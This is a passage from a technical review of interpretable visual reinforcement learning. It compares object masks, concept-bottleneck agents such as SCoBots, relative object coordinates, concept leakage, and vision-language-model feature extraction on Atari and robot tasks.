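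Pham and colleagues report that DeGuV outperformed earlier methods on robot-arm tasks, in a comparison that included SVEA, SGQN and MaDi, and that it transferred from simulation to a real arm without further training. The depth mask may not account for all of the improvement, because DeGuV also trains its encoder to give an image and its altered copy similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. A depth mask also could not single out the red circle in MaDi's robot task, because the circle was on a flat screen and the mask could only keep the screen as a whole.

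### Four ways to mask an Atari frame

Atari games make it possible to test masks against changes in layout and rules as well as appearance. OCCAM, the masking method that Blüml and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no mask to learn. It gets the objects' positions from OCAtari, a software library that locates the objects in Atari games, and applies a fixed rule to produce one of four inputs:

- **Object masks** keep the original pixels in a box around each object and black out the rest.
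- **Binary masks** fill each box with white.
- **Class masks** fill each box with a shade that indicates the object's class.
- **Object channels** put the boxes for each class in a separate binary image.

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on each input for 40 million frames of the original games, then tested them in altered versions. Hiding the background did little harm in the original games. Across the 11 games with detailed scores, agents with binary masks did better than agents with ordinary frames in seven, equally well in two, and worse in Amidar and Bowling. Some differences were large, such as in Ms. Pac-Man, where object channels more than doubled the score.

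The following scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the games played.

| Game | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Object channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Boxing, fighters recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Breakout, original | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 52 | 171 | 349 | 289 | 374 |
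| Freeway, original | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 23 | 22 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| River Raid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,833 | 2,932 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 384 | 264 |

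Agents with binary masks, class masks or object channels were almost unaffected by new colours, while agents with ordinary frames lost 95% of their score in one recoloured version of River Raid. Object masks helped less because they hide the background but keep each object's own colours. When all the cars in Freeway turned black, agents with object masks did as badly as agents with ordinary frames.

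These results also depend on OCAtari finding the objects whatever their colour. An agent outside a game emulator would need a detector that works from the image, and such a detector can fail in an unfamiliar scene, as Mask R-CNN did in SAM-G.

### Hiding something that matters

Irrelevant pixels are hard to define. Grooten and colleagues call a pixel a distraction if changing its value would never affect the best possible policy or its expected return, and conclude that distractions can be hidden safely. But this definition applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel of a large object rarely matters, so each of the object's pixels could count as a distraction, even though hiding them all would make the object disappear.

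River Raid shows what can happen when a mask leaves out something useful. The player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets, and OCCAM's masks remove the river's outline. Removing it made no difference to scores in the original game. Blüml and colleagues then tested the agents on a straight river that never changes width or splits. Agents trained on ordinary frames with DQN, an older algorithm, improved from 8,987 to 13,066, so the change doesn't necessarily make the game harder. PPO agents with ordinary frames lost 15% of their score, but agents with any of the four masks lost about two thirds.

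Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. An agent that cannot detect the banks must rely on what it has learned about where they usually are, which fails when the river changes. The mask, which was meant to prevent shortcuts, seems to have forced the agents to adopt one here. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, the masked features are under-specific because they leave out the banks. This problem did not show in the agents' scores in the original game.

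The masks also remove the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and agents with object channels fell from 7,188 points to 264 in the second maze. But agents with ordinary frames, which show the maze, dropped to 168, so the missing walls cannot fully explain the drop. In another test, the cars in Freeway stopped at the edge of the screen, leaving the road clear. Agents that had scored 32 or 33 in the original game averaged between 0 and 8, whichever of the five inputs they used. Masks did help in Pong when the opponent moved less, but in most of these tests removing irrelevant pixels did not correct the behaviour the agents had learned.

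Sorting objects into classes creates a different risk. One version of Amidar replaces the enemy warriors with pigs that behave the same way. Compared with the original game, scores went from 565 to 555 for agents with ordinary frames and from 520 to 531 for those with binary masks, but fell from 526 to 108 for those with object channels. The most likely reason is that the pigs went into a different channel from the warriors, so the agents saw no enemies in the channel where they had learned to expect them.

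### How much detail should the agent receive?

Removing too much of the image can make a task harder to learn, although removing too little leaves shortcuts in place. Blüml and colleagues, who developed OCCAM, also tested agents that received only a list of objects and their properties. In Boxing, these agents scored 100 both before and after the fighters were recoloured. But in the original Breakout they scored 49, compared with 380 for agents given object channels, and in River Raid they scored about half as much as the other agents. The researchers attribute these low scores to the loss of spatial structure, since a list of coordinates does not arrange objects in space as an image does. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the list covered two frames and the other inputs covered four.

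Object channels are a compromise, because they remove texture and colour but keep the layout of the screen. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) studied them in more depth, again in Atari games, in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*. They found that the channels made agents substantially more robust to changes absent from training, while scores in the original games remained competitive. Agents that received both channels and ordinary frames were also more robust and needed less training than agents that received only frames.

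Combining the two is simple, because a convolutional network can treat each channel as an extra layer of the image. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) gave an agent playing Frostbite its usual four frames plus eight object masks for each frame. The agent received 36 images instead of four, and only the first layer of the network had to change.

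Adding the frames back could help in games like River Raid, since the banks would be visible again. But it would also restore every background cue the mask had removed, and nothing would force the policy to rely on the channels instead. So it matters whether the combination is more robust than channels alone, as well as whether it improves on ordinary frames.

### What a person can learn from a mask

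The main objection to masks as explanations is that they show where an agent may get its information but not how it uses it. An object mask for Pong keeps the ball and both paddles, so it would look the same whether an agent followed the ball or, like HackAtari's agents, the opponent's paddle. In CoinRun, a mask that kept both the coin and the wall at the end of the level would be consistent with an agent that had learned to head for either one.

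How much a mask reveals about an agent's decisions also depends on how the method uses it. Bertoin and colleagues describe SGQN as "interpretable by design" because it can display its predicted saliency map while it acts. But the trained agent still receives the whole image, so pixels that the map marks as irrelevant can still affect its decisions. The map estimates what influences the critic, which makes it closer to post-hoc interpretation. Bertoin and colleagues also concede that such maps reflect a human idea of what a visual policy should look like.

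MaDi applies its mask before the agent acts, but a dimmed pixel still carries some information, which later layers could amplify. In the robot experiment, the mask was faint and dimmed fewer pixels than in the simulated tasks. Grooten and colleagues suggest that the agent may have needed to know where the whole screen was.

OCCAM and SAM-G set a much firmer limit on what the agent can use, because it never receives the colours of the hidden pixels. People chose which objects to keep, so the masks are not evidence of what the agent has learned to rely on, but they can rule out features it might have used. Anyone who looked at the masked frames from River Raid could have noticed that the banks were missing and expected trouble on a river with a different shape.

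## How can an agent decide from named objects and their relations?

An agent that works from a list of named objects can be easier to understand than one that works from masked images, especially if it chooses each action through a few readable comparisons. The most developed example is SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents), from Delfosse and colleagues.

### Why object properties are not enough

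Researchers first used concept bottlenecks to classify images. A bottleneck model for birds might detect concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" in a photograph, then predict the species from those concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can also intervene. If the network wrongly detects black wings, an expert can correct that value and the model will recompute the species.

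Each of these concepts describes a single bird, but an agent's best action usually depends on several objects at once, such as the ball and the paddle in Pong.

Relations matter even more if the decision part is a decision tree, because each test in an ordinary tree compares one number with a fixed threshold. Suppose a tree must decide whether the ball is above the paddle on a screen with 100 rows. One test is enough if the tree is given the difference between the two heights. With only the two separate heights, it needs at least 199 endpoints to be right every time, because each of the 100 cases where the heights are equal needs its own endpoint, and so does each of the 99 where the ball is one row higher.

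### From frames to an action

SCoBots split the policy into three stages:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu_{\mathcal F}\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects and their properties, $\Omega_t$. The relation extractor $\mu_{\mathcal F}$ applies a set of functions, $\mathcal F$, to those objects and outputs a list of numbers, $\Gamma_t$. The action selector $\rho$ then picks the action $a_t$. A person chooses the functions in $\mathcal F$, and training never changes them. They include the straight-line distance between two objects, the signed distance along each axis, an object's speed and velocity, and the point where one object's path will pass another.

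In the game Skiing, the player steers a skier downhill between pairs of flags. Delfosse and colleagues show a moment at which the agent turns right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Suppose the skier is at $x = 60$ and the left flag at $x = 82$. The decision then goes as follows:

1. The object extractor lists the skier and the flags with their coordinates.
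2. The relation extractor computes $D_x = 82 - 60 = 22$.
3. The tree compares 22 with 15. Since 22 is larger, it outputs RIGHT.

The skier is well to the left of the gap, so this is a sensible reason to turn right. If the skier and the flag were both 30 pixels further left, $D_x$ would still be 22 and this comparison would give the same result.

### Turning a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train with PPO directly. PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments to its parameters, and the choice of which question to put where in a tree cannot change gradually. Delfosse and colleagues therefore use PPO to train a small neural network on the relations, with two hidden layers of 64 units, for 20 million frames. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a tree to imitate the network:

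1. The network plays the game while VIPER records the inputs and the chosen action at each step.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network rarely encountered, and VIPER records what the network would have done in them.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to all the records. It repeats the process several times and keeps the tree that plays best.

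In its standard form, VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would cost a lot of reward.

The finished tree replaces the network, so someone who reads it is reading the policy the agent uses, unlike someone who looks at a saliency map. But a tree can grow too large to follow as a whole, and Delfosse and colleagues list shallower trees as future work.

### Scores on nine Atari games

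Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with PPO agents that received ordinary frames. People helped select the concepts for the "guided" SCoBots in the table, which also received extra rewards in some games.

| Game | Ordinary frames | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 23 | 161 |
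| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Agents that had to decide from objects and relations did not do much worse in these games than agents given ordinary frames, and sometimes they did better. But the agents given ordinary frames were a fairly weak comparison. The same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo with an older version of the Atari software, which does not randomly repeat the agent's previous action. The nine games also do not include Breakout and River Raid, where agents given only a list of objects did badly in Blüml and colleagues' tests.

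Removing the relations and leaving only the object properties made the tree-based agents worse in six of the nine games. It significantly affected the neural versions only in Seaquest, presumably because a network can work out a distance from two positions by itself.

More recent evidence suggests that networks also learn better from relative positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's coordinates $p_i$ with its position relative to an "anchor", usually the player's character:

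$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}.$$

They did the same for velocities. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player then produces the same numbers wherever the two are on the screen. The distance between any two other objects can still be calculated, because $\Delta p_i - \Delta p_j = p_i - p_j$.

Over 13 Atari games, replacing absolute coordinates with relative ones raised the average human-normalised score of a simple network from 0.62 to 0.77. It raised the average for a transformer, a larger kind of network that can take any number of objects, from 0.54 to 1.10. Agents given ordinary frames averaged 0.69, so an accurate list of objects in absolute coordinates was no better than pixels. In altered versions of the games, the transformer lost 4% of its score with relative coordinates and 30% with absolute ones. Given absolute coordinates, a network can compute the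 difference between two positions, but it apparently has to learn the right response again in each part of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues still used a neural network to choose actions, so only the inputs to their agents are interpretable.

### Guiding an agent through its concepts

Because each input to a SCoBot has a name, a person can change which inputs the agent uses or what it earns rewards for. Delfosse and colleagues call removing inputs "concept pruning". A person can remove whole objects, properties such as colour, relations between particular objects, and redundant actions. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the inputs to stop agents from relying on it.

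Pruning also saves computation, since five objects form 10 pairs but 20 objects form 190. Training on Seaquest took 25 hours without pruning and about 9 hours with it.

Pruning can also remove useful information. In Boxing, the researchers discarded the fighters' previous positions and several relations, and guided agents scored 69 while unguided ones scored 97. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) found a similar drop in Boxing, from 93 to 79, when they pruned the inputs of a neural version.

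The second method adds a reward based on the relations:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t.$$

Each coefficient $\alpha_{g_t}$ sets how much the agent gains or loses per unit of the relation $g_t$. For example, a negative coefficient on the distance to the ball rewards the agent for staying close to it.

Kangaroo shows why this might be necessary. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. At each step, the agent earned one point per pixel for walking in the correct direction on its floor, plus a fifth of a point per pixel for climbing. SCoBots guided by this reward completed the level every time, while unguided SCoBots and agents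 given ordinary frames did not complete it.

This is good evidence that named concepts make an agent easy to correct, but weaker evidence for the bottleneck itself, because an agent that sees ordinary frames could have trained on the same extra reward. The reward also encodes the route, since it is given for walking left on some floors and right on others. In a level with ladders in different places, it would reward walking the wrong way.

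In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags. They could easily state what this reward measured, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. Adding a reward for speed solved this. The guided agents scored −6,530, a human-normalised score of 0.83, while the unguided agents did worse than random play.

### Where the objects come from

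Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots the objects from OCAtari, which reads them from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to find them in the image. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out what the bytes mean by letting agents play while a simple vision program tracked objects by colour. They looked for bytes that changed with an object's position, then altered individual bytes to see what happened on the screen.

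Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than searching each frame by colour. It is also more accurate than learned detection. On seven games, OCAtari's memory reader had an average F1 score of 94%, where 100% means it found exactly the same objects as the colour-based program. Two methods that learn to find objects without labels averaged 77% and 32%. The memory reader can also follow objects that are briefly invisible, such as the blinking ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent that uses it may have information that a person watching the screen does not.

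Delfosse and colleagues also tested SCoBots with an extractor that had a 5% chance of missing an object and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents trained with the errors, so the test does not cover a detector that gets worse after training. It also used only the neural versions, and the errors might affect a tree with sharp thresholds more. For example, with independent errors of this size in both positions, a flag 20 pixels away would appear less than 15 pixels away in about 12% of frames.

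A real detector's mistakes are also less random than this, as Grandien and colleagues found when they built a SCoBot that learns its objects from pixels. Without any object labels, their extractor learns to reconstruct frames from separate objects and a background, using motion between frames to help locate the objects. It then sorts the objects into classes by similarity and tracks them over time. Grandien and colleagues extracted if-then rules from the trained network instead of a tree.

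The scores below are for networks with two hidden layers, which use pruned concepts in Pong and unpruned ones in Boxing. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Source of the objects | Decision part | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned from pixels | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned from pixels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
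| None (ordinary frames) | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The learned objects were nearly good enough in Pong. In Boxing, where the fighters change shape as they punch, the neural agent scored 28 points lower with them. The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it correctly detected only about four in five objects and often labelled trees as the skier. Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on that game. Other settings gave much worse results. In one, a set of rules for Pong scored −15.8 even with objects read from memory.

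The rules were also hard to interpret because there were many of them, their lists of conditions were long, and rules that recommended different actions could apply at the same time. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the rule set "lacks interpretability", although every term in it has a clear meaning.

All these scores come from the original games, so they do not show whether the learned extractor would still find the objects if their colours changed.

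### Concepts as a training aid for robots

Outside simulation, robots have no equivalent of Atari's memory to read. *CGGT*, an undated manuscript whose title stands for concept-guided grounded training, uses a simulator's data about the objects only during training. It trains one network to predict a mask of the relevant objects from a depth image, using the simulator's masks as the correct answers. A second network predicts the three-dimensional coordinates of the gripper and the objects from features inside the policy, which encourages the policy to keep that information. CGGT is not a strict bottleneck, because the robot's action depends on those features rather than on the predicted coordinates.

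The manuscript compares several versions on 11 simulated robot-arm tasks. The hardest test scenes change the lighting, colours and textures, and overlay another image on the view.

| Version | Average return in training scenes | Average return in hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 310 | 203 |
| No coordinate prediction | 289 | 140 |
| No training on the simulator's masks | 228 | 112 |
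| No mask at all | 273 | 11 |
| Strict bottleneck, with features forced to match the coordinates | 159 | 21 |

Concepts helped considerably as a training aid, but the strict bottleneck did badly even in the training scenes. The manuscript attributes the bottleneck's poor results to coordinates being hard for the network to learn from. The best earlier method, ManiWhere, scored 314 in training and 109 in the hardest scenes, but it was trained without the simulator's masks and coordinates. On a real robot arm, CGGT succeeded in 12% to 48% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 0% to 28% for ManiWhere.

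The predicted coordinates can help diagnose failures. The robot generally earned less reward when they were less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.61 between prediction error and reward. If a robot misses a cube and the predicted position is wrong, perception is the likely cause. But the policy could also contain correct coordinates and not use them.

### Clusters as concepts

PRISM dispenses with human definitions altogether. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, takes a trained agent's encoder and sorts its features into 64 clusters. A new policy then receives only the number of the nearest cluster:

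$$c = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(s) - \mu_k \rVert,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. In Go on a small 7-by-7 board, this policy won 99% of its games against a standard Go program, about the same as the original agent.

Pravetz changed the cluster number by hand 2,500 times, and the policy chose a different move in 69% of cases. Because the cluster number is the policy's only input apart from the rules on legal moves, this result is less informative than it sounds. A more useful test replaced the policy's moves with random ones whenever a particular cluster was active. Doing this for one cluster, active in 15% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 52%, while doing it for the most common cluster, active in 33%, cut the win rate by only 9 points.

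Pravetz also transferred policies between agents by matching their clusters. Two of the six transfers clearly succeeded, winning 70% and 76% of games. But these figures are hard to interpret because a policy that always gave the same response won 97% of its games against the same opponent. The transfers were also between agents that play the same game, so they do not test generalisation to a new environment.

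With this method, the score in Breakout fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz explains that frames that look alike can require opposite actions, depending on how the ball is moving. Cluster 16 is an interpretable feature only if someone can say what its positions have in common, and Pravetz leaves naming the clusters to future work.

### When concepts carry more than their names

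A concept's value in a bottleneck can carry information beyond its stated meaning, which researchers call leakage. The bottleneck then does not limit the decision to the named concepts. For example, a network that scores "wall close by on the left" from 0 to 1 might output 0.8 in kitchens and 0.9 in corridors. A person would read both as "yes", but the decision part could use the difference to recognise the room.

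Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's version of it and $Y$ the correct output. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage and inter-concept leakage are then

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

The model's version of a concept contains more information than the true concept would, about the answer in the first case and about a different concept in the second.

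Leakage can be severe. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bottlenecks to sort photographs into 100 classes, using random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy was still above 85%. These models computed the concepts from image features $\phi(x)$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the class from the concepts with another, $W_f$. But

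$$W_f W_c\, \phi(x) = W \phi(x),$$

so with enough concepts, the two steps amount to an ordinary classifier and the names make no difference. Adding a non-linear layer before the concepts made the names matter more, and accuracy with random strings fell by about 25 points. That still leaves it at roughly 60%, when guessing would be right 1% of the time. Tapli and colleagues say that their improved models need further checks for leakage.

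*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's proposed model passed. An earlier type of bottleneck that needs no human labels leaked strongly, because its classifier could infer the class from the exact concept values.

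A low leakage score can be misleading, though, because a model can get one by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of bottleneck and finds almost no leakage in one of them, which predicts the answer directly from the image.

All this work concerns image classification, but it helps to show which agents are at risk of leakage. SCoBots with objects from OCAtari should hardly leak, because their inputs are close to the true values and training the policy cannot alter the object extractor or the relation functions. The same separation prevents Grandien and colleagues' agents from learning to encode extra information in the coordinates. CGGT lacks this protection because it trains its features for reward and for coordinates at the same time.

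Agents can still take shortcuts when there is no leakage. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can infer where the ball is from a perfectly accurate value for the paddle's height.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. On a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 48% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed features was right 73% of the time and predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the first. Its training penalised wrong answers given after the true concept values were filled in, which taught it to respond properly when a person corrects a concept. For each species, the two models shared about four of their five most heavily weighted features.

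This defence of leakage is convincing for classifying birds in familiar kinds of photographs, but less so for an agent that has to work in a changed environment. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks. Unnamed features could supply the riverbanks missing from River Raid's list of objects, but they could also restore misleading background cues, as adding back the ordinary frames could. Adding the riverbanks as a named concept would avoid this, provided that someone notices they are missing.

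## Can vision-language models supply readable features for an unfamiliar environment?

Adding the riverbanks to a list of concepts would help only in River Raid. SCoBots needed people to choose relations and prune inputs for particular games, and much of that work has to be repeated for a new task. Several research groups have tried to automate it with a vision-language model, which can take a screenshot and a description of the task and list what an agent needs to know. The most complete attempt is iTRACE, whose first version was called SILVA.

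### From a screenshot to a list of features

As *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* describes it, the system builds an agent in four stages:

1. The vision-language model receives example images and a written description of the environment, and lists the features that matter for the next action.
2. The model writes a program that computes these features. The Segment Anything Model, which also finds the objects in SAM-G, first divides each image into segments. The program then uses each segment's position, size and main colour to pick out the relevant ones. If a feature is a speed, a second program compares two frames.
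3. The first program labels thousands of images, and a small convolutional network, the extractor, learns to predict the labels.
4. A decision tree learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the extractor's output.

The developers tested iTRACE in the Atari game Skiing, in a simulated motorway called Highway, and in BabyAI, where an agent must reach a red ball in a room containing other objects. The model produced these features:

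| Environment | Features |
|---|---|
| Skiing | Positions of the next gate's two poles, the nearest tree and the skier; the skier's sideways speed |
| BabyAI | Whether the ball is visible, and where; whether the way is blocked ahead, to the left and to the right |
| Highway | The car's position and speed; whether there is a lane on either side; position and speed of one vehicle in each of three lanes |

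The model is instructed to leave out any colour, shape or object type that does not affect the next action. In BabyAI, a green box and a blue key therefore both count only as obstacles. If the extractor recognised an unfamiliar object as an obstacle, the tree would treat it like any other obstacle.

The model can misplace objects when it labels every image itself. When the developers tried this on a picture with a labelled grid, ChatGPT-4o described one tree as just above another but placed it two columns to the side. They attribute such errors to the way these models divide an image into patches, which blurs the positions of objects that share a patch.

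### Fifty programs and a vote

Some of the programs are faulty, so iTRACE generates 50 and runs them all on 1,000 images. It discards any that crash or give the same output for every image, then groups the rest by their outputs and takes a program from the largest group.

| Environment | Crashed | Constant output | In the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 8% | 0% | 72% |
| BabyAI | 8% | 74% | 4% |
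| Highway | 0% | 90% | 4% |

In Skiing, 36 of the 50 programs agreed, but in BabyAI and Highway the winning groups had two programs each. iTRACE's developers say agreement was low mainly because the programs scaled relative distances differently, but the feature list for BabyAI contains no such distances. Two programs can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Testing the extractor's accuracy does not reveal such a mistake, because its developers compare its output with the program's output, not with the true state of the game. By that measure, SILVA's extractor had a typical error of at most 5% of each feature's range in Skiing, but up to 15% in Boxing. In Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the picture did not exactly match the simulated physics, and agents that learned from the extracted features did worse than agents given the true values.

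The extractor is used because the programs are slow. In BabyAI, the program took 751 seconds to process 128 images and the extractor took 0.34 seconds. At those rates, a million images would take the program 68 days and the extractor about 45 minutes. iTRACE achieved a speed-up of roughly 20,000 times in Skiing, but only about 1,100 to 3,400 times in BabyAI and Highway, which needed larger extractors.

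### One feature per question

SCoBots train a neural network and then copy it into a tree. iTRACE trains its tree directly, using what its developers call an interpretable control tree. Each node $i$ has a weight $w_i^j$ for every feature $x^j$, but uses only the feature $k$ with the largest weight, ignoring signs:

$$k = \arg\max_j |w_i^j|, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \alpha\,(w_i^k x^k - b_i) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

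The number $b_i$ sets the threshold, $\alpha$ sets how steep the node's response is during training, and $y_i$ determines which branch to follow. To let the tree learn through small adjustments, training calculates updates as if each node's output varied smoothly between 0 and 1, and uses a similar approximation for the choice of feature.

The following path through a BabyAI tree uses invented numbers. Suppose the ball is visible at $x = 0.2$, where 0 is the left edge of the image and 1 is the right edge. The agent is always at 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1.

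1. The first node's largest weight, 2, is on "ball visible", and its threshold is 1. Since $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$ is positive, the answer is yes.
2. The second node's largest weight, −4, is on the ball's horizontal position, and its threshold is −1.6. Since $-4 \times 0.2 + 1.6 = 0.8$ is positive, the answer is again yes. This node asks whether the ball is to the left of 0.4.
3. The path ends at a leaf, which scores each action with a simple formula: $3 - 5x$ for turning left, $5x - 2$ for turning right and 0 for moving forward. The scores are 2, −1 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 84%, 4% and 11%.

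A person can check each step, although the leaves are harder to read than the single actions at the end of an ordinary tree. They also need to know the extractor's conventions. When the ball is out of view, the extractor gives the ball's position as $x = 0$, $y = -5$, so a node that appears to test the ball's height may actually test whether the ball is visible.

iTRACE's developers did not measure interpretability directly, for example by asking people to predict an agent's next action. They cite an earlier user study of similar trees, which supports the claim only for small ones.

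The developers compared their trees with three alternatives: a convolutional network that acts from the image, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain neural network) given the same features, and a tree written entirely by the model. In SILVA's tests on Skiing, Boxing and Cart-pole, the trained trees outperformed the MLP and came close to the convolutional network. In Cart-pole the trees beat the convolutional network, which failed to pick up the angle of the pole. The result against the MLP is encouraging because it suggests that the tree's simplicity did not reduce performance. The developers published the scores only as charts, both for SILVA and for iTRACE in its three environments.

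### What has to be redone for each environment

iTRACE's claim to generalise concerns its method, so moving from Skiing to Highway requires a new feature list, new programs, a new set of labelled images, a new extractor and a new tree. No experiment changes an environment after training.

BabyAI comes closest to testing an unfamiliar environment because it rearranges the room in every episode, but the rooms all come from the same generator and look alike. If the room were repainted, the agent would have to rely on an extractor trained only on images of the original. SAM-G keeps its segmentation model running while the agent acts, so the agent benefits from what that model learned elsewhere. iTRACE is faster because it replaces the segmentation model and the program with a small network, but that network may fail in new settings as easily as any other encoder trained in one setting.

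People also still help produce the features. The written description for BabyAI states that there is exactly one red ball and no doors, and that a grey strip marks the edge of the room. The one for Highway explains how to measure a lane's width and identifies vehicles in the neighbouring lanes as the most immediate risk. The model's features then include those vehicles, which the description had already mentioned. The developers also designed different extractors for different environments, and in SILVA they rewrote the two-frame programs by hand to make them run faster.

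Even so, writing a page of description takes less work than programming every feature. SILVA used GPT-4o to list the features and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the programs. Both models were released in 2024, and newer ones may write fewer faulty programs.

### How accurate do the features have to be?

Adding features does not help if the extractor gets them wrong, and some errors matter far more than others. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies how to choose a small set of yes-or-no concepts from a larger bank, which a language model could supply. In their approach, a concept matters if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions.

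To make this precise, let $Q(s,a)$ be the future reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The difference between two states is the largest gap in $Q$ for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such difference between any two states with identical concepts. If the concepts are perfectly accurate, the best policy that uses only them loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, which is too loose to predict a score, but it shows why the chosen concepts should separate the states with the largest differences. Raman and colleagues built a selection algorithm on this principle. With perfectly accurate concepts, the algorithm did better than three simpler methods in four of five environments, but it did poorly in Pong.

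Their tests with imperfect concepts are more relevant to iTRACE. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reward in Cart-pole reached only 43 with concepts that were 85% accurate, compared with 77 at 95% accuracy. Concepts that were 95% accurate gave a reward of 93 in a small maze with a key and a door, but were not enough for good play in Pong. They also prove that no accuracy below 100% is safe in the worst case, because the errors could fall on the states that the agent most needs to tell apart. For example, an obstacle detector that is right 99% of the time is of little use if it fails whenever the obstacle is directly ahead.

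### Using faulty masks as hints

If a model's output is unreliable, one option is to train the agent with it but never let the agent depend on it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, call this concept-driven exploration. A language model reads a task such as "open the microwave door" and names the object involved, in this case the door handle. A second system, Grounded-SAM2, outlines the object in images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The policy must predict this outline from its own features, and the prediction error $L_{\text{mask}}$ also earns it a bonus:

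$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \gamma \cdot \min(L_{\text{mask}},\, 1).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The error is usually larger for unfamiliar views of the object, so the bonus encourages the robot to explore around the object. This helps in tasks where the only other reward comes at the end. The policy also keeps separate features for when the object is in view and when it is not, since the robot must grasp the object in the first case and search for it in the second.

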